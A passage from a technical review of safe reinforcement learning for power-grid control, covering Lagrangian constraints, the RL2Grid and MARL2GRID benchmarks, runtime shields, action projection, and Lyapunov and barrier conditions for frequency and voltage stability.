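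The update can also raise λ much faster than it can lower it. With a budget of 1, λ can fall by at most 0.1 per update, because the cost cannot be less than zero. One batch of episodes with an average cost of 50 raises it by 4.9, and undoing that takes at least 49 updates. With a budget of zero, λ in this basic form can never fall, so a few failures early in training, when almost every policy fails, can leave a heavy penalty in place permanently.

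The method also needs breaches to learn from, because λ rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget. This is another reason to train in a simulator. Even after training, the budget applies to the average over many episodes, and the method does not block individual actions.

### What an average can hide

Two very different grid policies can both meet a budget of one overloaded minute a day on average. One overloads a single line for one minute every day, which is a routine problem. The other causes no overloads for 999 days and 1,000 minutes of them on the next. If the cost counts each line separately, those 1,000 minutes could mean 50 lines overloaded for 20 minutes, and protection systems would probably have started a cascade well before the 20 minutes were up.

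Training may not reveal the difference. In a sample of 100 days, the second policy has a 90% chance of showing no overload. Its measured overload is then zero and λ falls, so training relaxes the penalty on the more dangerous policy. If the sample includes the bad day, the measured average is 10 minutes a day and λ rises by 0.9.

Gu and colleagues describe another kind of constraint, which requires the total cost to stay within the budget with at least a stated probability. If the budget is five overloaded minutes on any one day, the first policy always meets it and the second meets it on 99.9% of days. A required probability of 99% would accept both policies, so it must be above 99.9% to rule out the second. Even then, the constraint treats six overloaded minutes and 1,000 as the same failure. Constraints on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, also account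 for the size of the breach.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) raise a related objection in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. Expected cost does not show whether the present state is leading towards a breach, and the policy has less to learn from as it improves and breaches become rare. They instead estimate future risk on a scale from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the estimate is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first breach. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, it is 0.89 for a breach an hour away and 0.055 for one a day away. The policy can therefore learn that a state is dangerous before any line exceeds its limit.

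Hao and colleagues' method does not use λ. It calculates one change to the policy that would raise the return and another that would reduce the risk. When the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other before combining them. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, the trained policy stayed within its limits from every starting state tested, and its score was on average 1.05% below the best possible. They did not test the method on a power grid. Their proof that each update improves both return and risk assumes exact gradients and a system in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of a grid with random faults.

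### The RL2Grid benchmark

RL2Grid is the most direct test of these methods on grid operation. Researchers at MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Edinburgh built it with three grid companies: RTE in France, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. It has 39 tasks on seven simulated grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 tasks the policy changes the grid's topology, and in the other seven it adjusts generators and any batteries the grid has. All the grids include planned maintenance, and four of the larger ones also have an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

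The topology tasks come in levels of difficulty. Marchesini and colleagues created these levels by running simulations for 72 hours and ranking the actions by how long the grid survived after each. The easiest level includes only the top 50 actions.

Each topology task also has two constrained versions, which adds another 64 tasks. The first constraint covers load shedding and islanding. Its cost at each step is

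c = 1 if generation is below demand, plus 1 if part of the grid has separated

The budget is zero, so a single failure in an episode breaks the constraint. The second constraint covers overloads:

c = number of overloaded lines + number of lines disconnected because of an overload

This cost adds up over the episode and has to stay within a fixed budget. It does not depend on how severe an overload is, so a line at a loading of 1.01 adds as much as one at 1.5. The simulator disconnects a line after it has been overloaded for more than two steps (ten minutes).

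The paper's main text sets a budget of zero for load shedding and islanding, but its appendix lists 50 for these and zero for overloads. The appendix has probably swapped the two budgets, because an episode ends at the first case of load shedding or islanding, so that cost could never get near 50.

Marchesini and colleagues tested four standard training methods. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of every action and choose the one with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. TD3 works only with continuous actions such as generator output. For topology actions, they also combined three of the methods with rules based on what human operators do. Under the idle rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. Under the recovery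 rule, it returns the grid to its original topology during those periods, one substation at a time.

The table shows survival, the share of a month that the grid kept running. The topology columns give results at the easiest level for the method alone, with the idle rule, and with the recovery rule.

| Grid | Topology, PPO | Topology, DQN | Topology, SAC | Generators, PPO | Generators, SAC | Generators, TD3 |
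|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 / 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.56 / 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.06 / 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.07 / 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 / 0.18 / 0.28 | 0.07 / 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

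On the smallest grid, PPO with the idle rule survived almost the whole month. On the larger grids, no method survived more than 29% of the month, or about eight days. Every run was limited to 48 hours of computing time, and longer training might have helped. The rules slowed the simulation, which left time for fewer training steps, but they still usually improved survival.

The recovery rule, which restores the original topology, did better than doing nothing in all nine comparisons on the larger grids. The paper concludes that doing nothing works better, but the results support this only for the smallest grid.

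Both rules respond to present line loading and ignore N-1 security, so they would not prepare the grid for the loss of a line. The survival scores may not reflect this weakness. Marchesini and colleagues recognise that random line losses cannot replace a full N-1 test, and want future versions to check every possible loss or search for the most damaging ones.

Marchesini and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on the constrained tasks, using the smallest grid and the 50 best actions. It failed to control the grid, frequently exceeded its budgets, and had even more severe overloads than the unconstrained policies. They suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. The form of the load-shedding constraint may also have contributed. A breach ends the episode immediately, so the cost adds little to what the policy already learns from losing its survival reward. With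 a budget of zero, the basic update also cannot lower λ after the failures of early training.

### Constrained learning after RL2Grid

A follow-up benchmark, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), tests whether it helps to split each grid into areas and give each area its own policy. All the policies share one reward and one set of costs, since an action in one area can overload a line in another. The benchmark uses MAPPO, a version of PPO for several policies. The results below are for topology actions on the 14-substation grid, tested on two years of data.

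| Method | No constraint | Load shedding and islanding | Line overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several policies (MAPPO) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| One policy (PPO) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Doing nothing | 0.18 | – | – |

Three of the four constrained results are well below the score for doing nothing, and the fourth is just above it. An episode lasts 28 days, so a survival of 0.01 means the grid failed after about seven hours. Yet the paper describes its results on meeting the constraints as promising.

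The way the benchmark adds up cost may explain how both can be true. Overload costs accumulate only while the grid is running, so the total stays low if the grid fails after seven hours. A policy could therefore meet its overload budget through an early blackout. Dividing the cost by the hours survived, or adding a cost for the hours lost, would remove this advantage.

The idle rule had raised PPO's survival to 0.99 in RL2Grid, but survival settled at around 0.20 when the rule was used with several policies. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule left the policies too few chances to learn the coordinated steps across areas that useful topology changes often require.

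Generator control worked better, though these tests used no constraints. On the grid with 118 substations, one policy reached a survival of 0.67 and several policies reached 0.58, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing. The tests included a rule that reconnects available lines and then waits while loading is low, and a simpler reward of one minus the average line loading. Averaging across lines can hide an overload, as averaging over time can. For example, nineteen lines at a loading of about 0.36 and one at 1.2 have the same average as twenty lines at 0.4.

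In 2025, Marzari and colleagues got a more encouraging result with constraints on a much smaller grid, which had six substations, four generators and three loads. The policy adjusted generators, and the cost function counted each time a line exceeded 95% of its capacity, so the policy had some warning before a real overload.

Their method addresses the shortage of examples by saving each state in which the policy takes an unsafe action during training. Later episodes start from either an ordinary random state or a saved one, so the policy gets more training on situations it handled badly. The share of episodes that start from saved states falls to zero by the end of training. Otherwise, the measured cost would reflect an unusually dangerous grid, and λ would settle at a value too high for normal operation.

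Marzari and colleagues added this to Lagrangian PPO and to a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In both cases, it balanced reward and cost better than the Lagrangian method alone. They did not repeat the test on the grids with 14 or more substations, and the policy adjusted only six continuous quantities, so it is unclear whether the method would work with thousands of topology actions.

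## Checking each action before it is carried out

Constrained training makes unsafe actions rarer, but a trained policy can still choose one. A shield is a component outside the policy that checks each action before it reaches the grid or the railway.

At every step, the policy reads its observation and proposes an action. A model of the network then predicts the result, such as the loading of every line five minutes later, and the shield compares the prediction with the limits. If the action passes, it goes ahead unchanged. If it fails, the shield either blocks it, so that the controller does nothing, or replaces it with another action.

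In the earlier example of three parallel lines, the shield would reject a proposal to switch off the first line because the model predicts an overload on the second. It could substitute redispatch. This requires only a correct power-flow calculation, not experience of blackouts.

### Ruling out actions in advance

Engineers can build an action mask into the design by leaving risky actions off the list the agent chooses from. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) restricts its agents' actions to preserve what it calls structural N-1 security, so the loss of one line does not automatically black out the grid. A fixed list takes no computing time during operation, but it can't reflect how heavily the lines are loaded on a given day.

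*Real-Time Optimal Power Flow Method via Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), published in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, combines a mask based on engineering knowledge with Lagrangian training. The trained policy satisfies its limits "as much as possible" but is not guaranteed to satisfy them.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shielding into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), adapting an earlier method for enforcing safety rules on running systems. They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule can be as simple as keeping more than one litre of water in a tank, or it can involve time, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds after it opens. A switching cooldown on a power line has the same form as the valve rule.

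An algorithm builds the shield by solving a game between the controller and its environment. The environment makes a move, such as a fault or a rise in demand, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the system ever breaks a rule. The algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rules and removes any in which some move by the environment leaves the controller without a safe response. Removing those states may leave others without a safe response, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system inside it.

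Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so the shield must keep it out of every state in which braking would be too late.

The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the policy's choice afterwards. Either way, the guarantee holds during training and in use, whatever the learning algorithm. The guarantee depends on the model behind the game, which can be coarse but must include everything the real system might do. On a grid, the main obstacle is the number of possible states. With 186 lines, each in or out of service, there are about 10⁵⁶ combinations, without counting power flows. The method is better suited to problems with few variables, such as train braking, where researchers have proved shields correct.

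### Simulating the proposed action

On a large grid, simulating only the actions the policy suggests takes far less computation than simulating every possible action. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) tested this approach in Grid2Op over 52 one-week scenarios, repeated with 20 random seeds. Its policy learned by imitation, from simulated scores for many possible actions, rather than by reinforcement learning.

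The policy ranks 2,030 topology actions. When the loading of any line exceeds 0.9, the controller simulates the actions in order of rank and carries out the first one that brings every line below 0.9. If none of them would, the controller takes no action. This rule is rather strict, because it rejects an action that would cut the highest loading from 1.2 to 0.95.

Another version adds an N-1 check. It takes the ten highest-ranked actions, simulates the loss of each line after each action, and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. The check leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascade. Checking the other 185 lines takes 1,850 outage calculations, far fewer than masking every unsafe action would need. If every action fails the check, the controller goes back to comparing loadings without outages.

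| Controller | Median survival (of 2,016 steps) |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 229 |
| Greedy rule, no learning | 1,014 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,026 |
| Reinforcement learning with a search for robust topologies | 1,263 |
| Imitation learning | 1,293 |
| Imitation learning with N-1 check | 1,299 |

The greedy rule, which takes the action that looks best at the time, provides about three quarters of the improvement over doing nothing. The N-1 check adds only six steps, or half an hour. It raises the mean competition score from 43.8 to 44.4, a small gain given the standard deviation of more than 3 between seeds. The paper's significance tests compare the N-1 version with other controllers, but not with the same policy without the check.

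The same experiments also showed that one check was too strict. Grid2Op rejected any action that assigned a disconnected line to a busbar, which ruled out every action at the substations on both ends of that line. After a simple correction, an existing reinforcement learning policy improved from 1,160 to 1,468 steps on a second measure of survival, which first takes the median for each scenario.

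### Malik's shielded policy

In the preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) makes a much stronger claim for shielding, describing safety as a "runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every step however poor the policy is. Malik trained policies on a 14-substation grid in Grid2Op and limited each episode to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In the hierarchical version, a policy chooses an abstract topology action and a separate layer checks it before carrying it out.

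| Controller | Small grid with forced outages: steps | Average peak loading | Interventions per episode | Large grid: steps | Average peak loading | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield without hierarchy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy without shield | – | – | – | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

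On the small grid, adding a shield to the plain policy tripled its survival. But average peak loading with the shield was 1.14, so lines still exceeded their limits and the limit was not an invariant. The forced outage may have overloaded a line before the controller could respond, no safe action may have been left, or the replacement action may also have been unsafe. Malik does not separate these causes.

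The paper is also inconsistent about the action that replaces an unsafe one. In the main text, the shield looks for the safe action that changes the fewest controls, though a later passage mentions only a "conservative fallback action". In the appendix, the shield does nothing. The loading limit is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. The main text lists redispatch and reconnecting lines among the available actions, while the appendix allows only waiting or switching off a single line. If the appendix is right, the controller could neither adjust generators nor restore a lost line, and the best policy may have spent most of its time waiting. The paper doesn't compare the policy with doing nothing, which would have settled this.

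The results on the large grid do not support Malik's conclusion that plain reinforcement learning is insufficient, because the plain policy survived all 200 steps with almost the same peak loading as the full system. The paper's description of this grid is also unreliable, since the 59 lines it gives in one place are too few to connect the 118 busbars it gives in another.

Malik averaged the outage results over 20 episodes, compared with a default of five elsewhere, but did not report how much they varied. The text still contains instructions to replace the figures. The study suggests that a shield can help a weak policy after an outage, but it is poor evidence for any guarantee.

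### Recoverable states

Malik's shield checks only one step ahead, so an action can pass the check and still leave no safe action for the next step. Suppose a town uses 150 MW. A local power plant supplies 60 MW, and a line with a limit of 100 MW supplies the rest. The plant can change its output by at most 20 MW per step. Demand will stay at 150 MW for the next step and then rise to 190 MW.

| Change in plant output now | Line loading after one step | Lowest possible loading after two steps |
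|---|---|---|
| −5 MW | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| None | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| +10 MW | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| +20 MW | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A one-step check accepts all four actions. If the policy lowers the plant's output by 5 MW to save fuel, the plant can supply at most 75 MW when demand rises, and the line has to carry 115 MW. Only load shedding can then prevent the overload.

A state is recoverable if at least one sequence of available actions from it keeps the system within its limits. Raising the plant's output by 10 MW leads to a recoverable state, while lowering it leads to one that looks safe but is not recoverable. Alshiekh and colleagues use a stricter condition, the winning region, which contains only states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does.

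Doing nothing also leads to an overload in this example, so a shield that always falls back on doing nothing would replace one unsafe action with another. In Grid2Op, waiting can also let the emulated protection disconnect an overloaded line, and Fabrizio and colleagues (2025) note in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that this can leave the grid unable to meet demand. Any replacement action therefore needs the same check as the original proposal. On a railway, holding a train prevents a collision but can contribute to a deadlock.

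### Checking several steps ahead

Simulating every possible sequence of actions quickly becomes impractical because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 50 possible actions at each step, there are 2,500 sequences of two steps and 125,000 of three.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) checks each action using a backup policy, a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup policy for up to N further steps. It accepts the action if the system stays within its limits throughout and reaches a region where the backup policy can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately. It should be able to recover, because the previous check required a safe recovery in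 simulation.

For N = 12, this takes 13 simulated steps per proposal instead of a search through every sequence. However, the shield rejects some actions from which a better controller could have recovered. If the backup policy in the town example raised the plant's output by only 10 MW per step, the shield would accept only the +20 MW action. It would reject +10 MW because the line would reach a loading of 1.10.

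The check must also account for random demand and faults. Goodall and Belardinelli allow a small probability of failure at each step, chosen so that the probabilities add up to an acceptable total. If the total risk over a 30-day Grid2Op episode is 1%, each of the 8,640 steps can have a risk of only about one in 864,000. At every step, the shield would need to run about 2.6 million random simulations without a failure to confirm a risk this low with 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli instead calculate the risk directly using Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state along with its uncertainty.

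The method caused no safety violations in simulated control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. It assumes that engineers already have a linear backup controller and know the region of states in which it can keep the system safe. On a transmission grid, that region would change whenever a line went out of service.

*RECREG* (2026) also learns the backup policy. As the backup improves, the shield can allow more actions. Early in training, however, the shield may wrongly accept unsafe actions, so this kind of learning should still be done in a simulator.

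Even with a fixed backup policy, a thorough check takes a lot of computation. Checking 12 steps for every combination of 100 possible demand forecasts and 186 line outages requires 223,200 power-flow calculations. If each takes a millisecond and they run one after another, the check takes nearly four minutes of a five-minute step. Several processors could share the work, but a check that takes minutes could not protect against a frequency or voltage collapse that lasts seconds.

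### Errors in the model

A shield can miss unsafe actions if its model is wrong or incomplete. A check based on SBB's records in 2005 would have used the same incorrect line limit as the planners, and a check limited to line loading would have missed the rising voltage in Spain in 2025.

Forecasts cause similar errors. If actual loadings can be 8% higher than predicted, a predicted loading of 0.95 may turn out to be 1.03. A threshold of 0.92 would keep the actual loading just below 1, while the threshold of 0.98 in Malik's appendix allows for an error of only about 2%. But a lower threshold also rejects more actions that would have been useful.

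Grid2Op experiments reveal little about these problems because the check uses the same grid equations and line limits as the simulated grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator's model.

### Replacing an action with the nearest safe one

When an action consists of continuous quantities such as generator output, a shield can use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that meets the limits. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as

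Φ(s, a) = the ã that minimises ½‖ã − a‖², subject to g(s, ã) ≤ 0

Here, s is the state, a is the proposed action, ã is a possible replacement, and g measures how far an action exceeds each limit. The definition of a safe action also requires that some policy can keep the system safe afterwards, so g must account for later steps as well as the present one.

Suppose two distant power plants, A and B, supply the 240 MW on the three parallel lines. The overload disappears when their combined output is no more than 228 MW. If the policy proposes 150 MW from A and 90 MW from B, projection reduces each by 6 MW, to 144 MW and 84 MW. Plants near the city supply the other 12 MW.

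The nearest safe action is not always the best one. If generator A burns much more expensive fuel, taking all 12 MW off A would save more money. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) makes the general objection that projection picks the closest safe action without considering its effect on long-term performance. Searching for the best safe action avoids this problem, but often takes too long for real-time use.

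In the example, the limit is a simple sum. A full grid calculation has to satisfy the alternating-current power-flow equations, which Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, write as

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ |Yᵢₖ| cos(θᵢ − θₖ − αᵢₖ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ |Yᵢₖ| sin(θᵢ − θₖ − αᵢₖ)

Pᵢ is the active power entering the network at busbar i, and Qᵢ is the reactive power. V is voltage, θ is the angle of the voltage wave, and |Yᵢₖ| and αᵢₖ describe the electrical connection between busbars i and k. A grid with 118 busbars has 236 of these equations, plus limits on voltage, generators and lines.

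Solving an optimal power flow problem usually means finding the cheapest generator settings that satisfy all of the grid's constraints. For projection, the solver instead searches for the settings closest to the policy's proposed action. Because the power flow equations multiply voltages together and involve sines and cosines, the set of safe actions is generally not convex, so a point halfway between two safe actions may be unsafe. The solver may then stop at a safe action that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall, or fail to find a solution in time. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this by assuming a convex safe set, which always has a single nearest action.

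Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, consider the full optimal power flow calculation unsuitable for continuous online control, especially under tight limits. Simplified convex versions are faster, but their solutions may not be physically exact. A neural network responds in milliseconds, but running an optimal power flow calculation after each action it proposes loses much of that speed.

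Hussain and colleagues' method uses projection only to enforce the limits of individual devices, which here are power-electronic links between distribution lines. These limits depend on a few quantities inside each device, so the projection can be part of the policy. A separate classifier predicts whether the combined action would break the network's voltage limits, and if so, a second policy corrects it. On a test network of 123 busbars, they found the method competitive with the full power-flow calculation. Its network safety guarantee is only probabilistic, because a trained classifier can be wrong.

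*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) approximates the calculation with a neural network and bounds how far the result can exceed a limit. If the bound for a line is 3 MW, engineers can train the network with a limit of 97 MW to keep the line within its real limit of 100 MW.

### Policies that rely on the shield

Projection can prevent training from correcting a policy's mistakes. In the example with two plants, proposals of 150 and 90 MW, 160 and 100 MW, and 200 and 140 MW all become 144 and 84 MW. The grid responds identically to each, so all three earn the same reward and training does not favour the mildest error. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A policy trained this way may perform well while the shield corrects its actions but still propose badly unsafe ones, which becomes a serious problem if the shield fails.

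The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

new reward = r − w‖a − Φ(s, a)‖²

With w = 0.01, the three proposals lose 0.72, 5.12 and 62.72 units of reward, so the policy can learn to stay closer to the limits.

Researchers also have to decide which action the learning algorithm should associate with the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action that was actually executed. Another approach treats the shield as part of the environment and keeps the policy's proposed action in the training data. Markgraf and colleagues compared this second approach with building the projection into the policy in four simulated tasks, including a building energy system that had to balance indoor temperature against electricity costs.

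With TD3, treating projection as part of the environment often worked better than putting it inside the policy, where some runs failed to converge. Once each approach had a suitable correction penalty, projection inside the policy did at least as well. With A2C, a method whose policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution, the two approaches were equivalent. Penalties helped A2C in three tasks but slightly reduced performance in the fourth, where a vehicle had to steer close to obstacles. Projection also slows training. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it at least quadrupled computing time on a simple pendulum task.

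Operators can check whether a policy depends on its shield by counting how often the shield intervenes and by running the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off. In Malik's outage tests, the shield overrode the non-hierarchical policy about once every seven steps. When Malik removed the shield from the hierarchical policy on the large grid, average peak loading rose from 0.87 to 0.98, although every run still lasted 200 steps. Malik did not report the same comparison under forced outages, where losing the shield would probably matter more.

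## Keeping voltage and frequency stable

A shield that predicts line loading five minutes ahead would miss most voltage and frequency failures, which can develop in seconds. More frequent checks help only partly, because a policy can stay within its limits at every step while it makes the grid oscillate more and more.

Suppose groups of generators are swinging against each other, and the frequency at one power station moves 0.02 Hz above and below 50 Hz. A policy adjusts a battery to counteract this but reacts slightly late, so each swing is 10% larger than the last. If the frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, a check on the next state would accept every action for the next 33 swings. By then the swings contain more than 500 times as much energy as at the start, because energy grows with the square of their size, and the battery may be too small to stop them. A policy that works this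 fast needs a condition on how the grid's state changes over time, as well as a limit on the state itself.

### How fast frequency falls

The swing equation is Newton's second law for a rotating generator. For a whole grid it gives

rate of change of frequency = f₀ × (generation − demand) / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency and S is the total rating of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning mass could supply their full rated output.

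If a 50 Hz system with 40 GVA of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1.5 GW of generation, its frequency falls at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 40), or about 0.23 Hz per second. Without any response, the frequency reaches 49 Hz, where load shedding starts in continental Europe, after about 4.3 seconds. With half the inertia, it takes about 2.1 seconds.

Wind farms, solar plants and batteries usually connect through inverters, power-electronic devices with no spinning mass, so replacing conventional generators with them makes the frequency fall faster. But inverters can change their output very quickly. If batteries in the example added 3 GW for every hertz of deviation, they would replace the lost 1.5 GW once the frequency had fallen by 0.5 Hz, and it would settle near 49.5 Hz. Engineers call this proportional response droop control. An inverter can follow almost any other curve relating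 power output to frequency just as easily, and researchers use reinforcement learning to look for a better one.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, write a separate swing equation for each busbar:

M × dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − (power leaving along the lines)

Here ω is the local frequency's deviation from nominal, M is the inertia, p is local generation minus demand, and D is the automatic response of generators and loads. The policy u(ω) sets how much the inverter lowers its output. The power leaving along the lines depends on the differences in voltage angle between busbars, and this dependence lets generators swing against each other.

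### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function assigns every state of a system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number always falls as the system moves, the system ends up at the target. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl is an example, because friction reduces it until the marble rests at the bottom.

For a single generator with no imbalance, V = ½Mω² works. Inserting the swing equation gives

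dV/dt = −Dω² − ω × u(ω)

The first term is never positive. The second is never positive either if u has the same sign as ω, which means the policy lowers output when the frequency is high and raises it when the frequency is low. V then falls regardless of the exact values of M and D.

A control barrier function measures the margin to a limit and allows it to shrink only at a limited rate. For a lower limit of 49 Hz, the margin is h = f − 49 and the condition is

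dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.2 per second, the frequency can fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second at 50 Hz, 0.1 Hz per second at 49.5 Hz, and not at all at 49 Hz, so it never drops below the 49 Hz limit. After the loss of 1.5 GW, batteries would have to supply at least 0.22 GW immediately, 0.86 GW at 49.5 Hz and the full 1.5 GW at 49 Hz.

If the batteries can supply only 1 GW, no action satisfies the condition once the frequency falls below about 49.39 Hz. If they always supplied just the minimum, the frequency would reach 49 Hz after about 10 seconds, compared with 13 seconds if they went to full output at once. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists the question of whether a permitted action exists among the main open problems of barrier methods.

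A Lyapunov function shows that the frequency will settle, but it may drop below 49 Hz before it does. A barrier function keeps the frequency above 49 Hz but allows it to oscillate above that level indefinitely. According to Kushwaha and Biron, methods that combine the two have been the most active part of the field since 2022. They also warn that when a neural network learns the Lyapunov function, the function may be wrong in states unlike the training data. The voltage and frequency policies below avoid this risk by using Lyapunov functions derived from the grid equations.

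### A frequency policy with a fixed shape

After a loss of generation, frequency settles at a new value ω* rather than returning to nominal by itself. It is then not enough for u to have the same sign as ω. The term that has to be non-negative becomes

(ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*))

Since nobody knows ω* in advance, this must hold for any value of ω*, and it does if u is monotone, meaning it never decreases as ω rises. Cui and colleagues prove that if every inverter follows a monotone curve based on its own local frequency, the grid returns to a single steady state. Their Lyapunov function adds the energy stored in the angles between busbars to the kinetic energy of the generators.

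The theorem assumes lines without losses, fixed voltages, and an angle of less than 90° between connected busbars. A steady state must also exist, which means the lines can carry the power that remains after the disturbance. The theorem holds for almost any inertia and network layout. Inverters may have output limits, because a curve that flattens at its maximum is still monotone.

Cui and colleagues state that the grid recovers from any starting frequencies as long as the angles start below 90°. This claim looks too broad, because a generator that starts fast enough can pass 90° before the policy slows it down, and the proof no longer applies after that.

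They build the condition into the neural network. Each curve consists of straight pieces:

u(ω) = q₁ max(ω, 0) + q₂ max(ω − b₂, 0) + q₃ max(ω − b₃, 0) + …

with a similar set for negative ω. The slope of each piece is the sum of all the weights up to that point. Weights of 1, 3 and −2, for example, give slopes of 1, 4 and 2. Individual weights can be negative, but their running total cannot. The training algorithm adjusts the slopes directly and only allows values of zero or more, so every policy it tries is monotone, including the poor ones early in training. With enough pieces, the network can come as close as needed to any smooth monotone curve through zero.

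Cui and colleagues ran their tests on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England power grid with ten generators. An unrestricted neural network also appeared to learn well, and its training loss levelled off, but the grid oscillated violently when they used it for control. They explain that training can cover only a limited number of runs. Each run also simulated only two seconds, during which a slowly growing oscillation adds little to the loss.

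The monotone policy remained stable. Its average loss, which combines the largest frequency deviation with control effort, was about 11% lower than that of the best linear droop control. After a sudden rise in demand, the frequency fell by a similar amount under both, but the monotone policy used much less power. The simulation used a more detailed generator model than the proof, which makes the result more convincing. However, the disturbances were small, with starting deviations of up to 0.15 Hz, compared with the 1 Hz fall in the earlier example.

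### Voltage on local networks

Distribution networks, which carry power from substations to customers, are often radial, with only one path from the substation to each customer. Rooftop solar panels can raise the voltage on these networks within seconds when the sun comes out. The panels' inverters can correct the voltage by absorbing or supplying reactive power.

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) applied the monotone idea to this problem. The same group extended it to controllers that act at intervals instead of continuously, as Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*. In a simplified model, the voltages are

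v = Xq + v

where q is the reactive power from each inverter and X depends on the reactance of the lines, the property that makes reactive power affect voltage. (To keep the equation linear, v is the square of the voltage.) At every step of length ΔT, each controller changes q at a rate u(v) based on its own voltage.

A single busbar with a single target voltage shows what the theorem requires. If the controller responds to a deviation in proportion, then

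next deviation = (1 − k) × present deviation

where k is the steepness of the response multiplied by X and ΔT. With k = 0.5, the deviation halves at each step. With k = 1.5, the voltage overshoots the target but still ends up half as far away as before. With k = 2.1, it overshoots by 10% more each time, like the swings at the start of this section. The response must therefore oppose the deviation, and k must be below 2.

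For a whole network, Feng and colleagues write the condition as

−(2/ΔT) X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0

The symbol ≺ is the matrix equivalent of "less than". The right-hand side requires every controller to push against the deviation, and the left-hand side limits how hard it may push. The Lyapunov function measures the size of the next voltage correction, which shrinks at every step if the condition holds.

The proof also assumes that the network is radial, that line losses are negligible and that every line has positive reactance. The controllers do nothing while the voltage is within its band, usually 5% either side of nominal. Outside it, their response must grow without limit as the deviation grows. Finally, the proof assumes that the background voltage stays constant while the controllers act, which a fast-changing load such as a data centre could violate.

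Feng and colleagues compared three controllers in 500 simulated voltage disturbances on each test network. One was linear. The other two were neural networks trained with DDPG, the method from which TD3 was developed, and only one of them had the monotone restriction. The table gives the average number of steps to recovery and the average reactive power used.

| Test network | Linear | Monotone DDPG | Plain DDPG | Plain DDPG: failed to recover |
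|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 busbars, three-phase | 19.8 steps, 47 Mvar | 14.6 steps, 30 Mvar | 73.3 steps, 118 Mvar | 66% |
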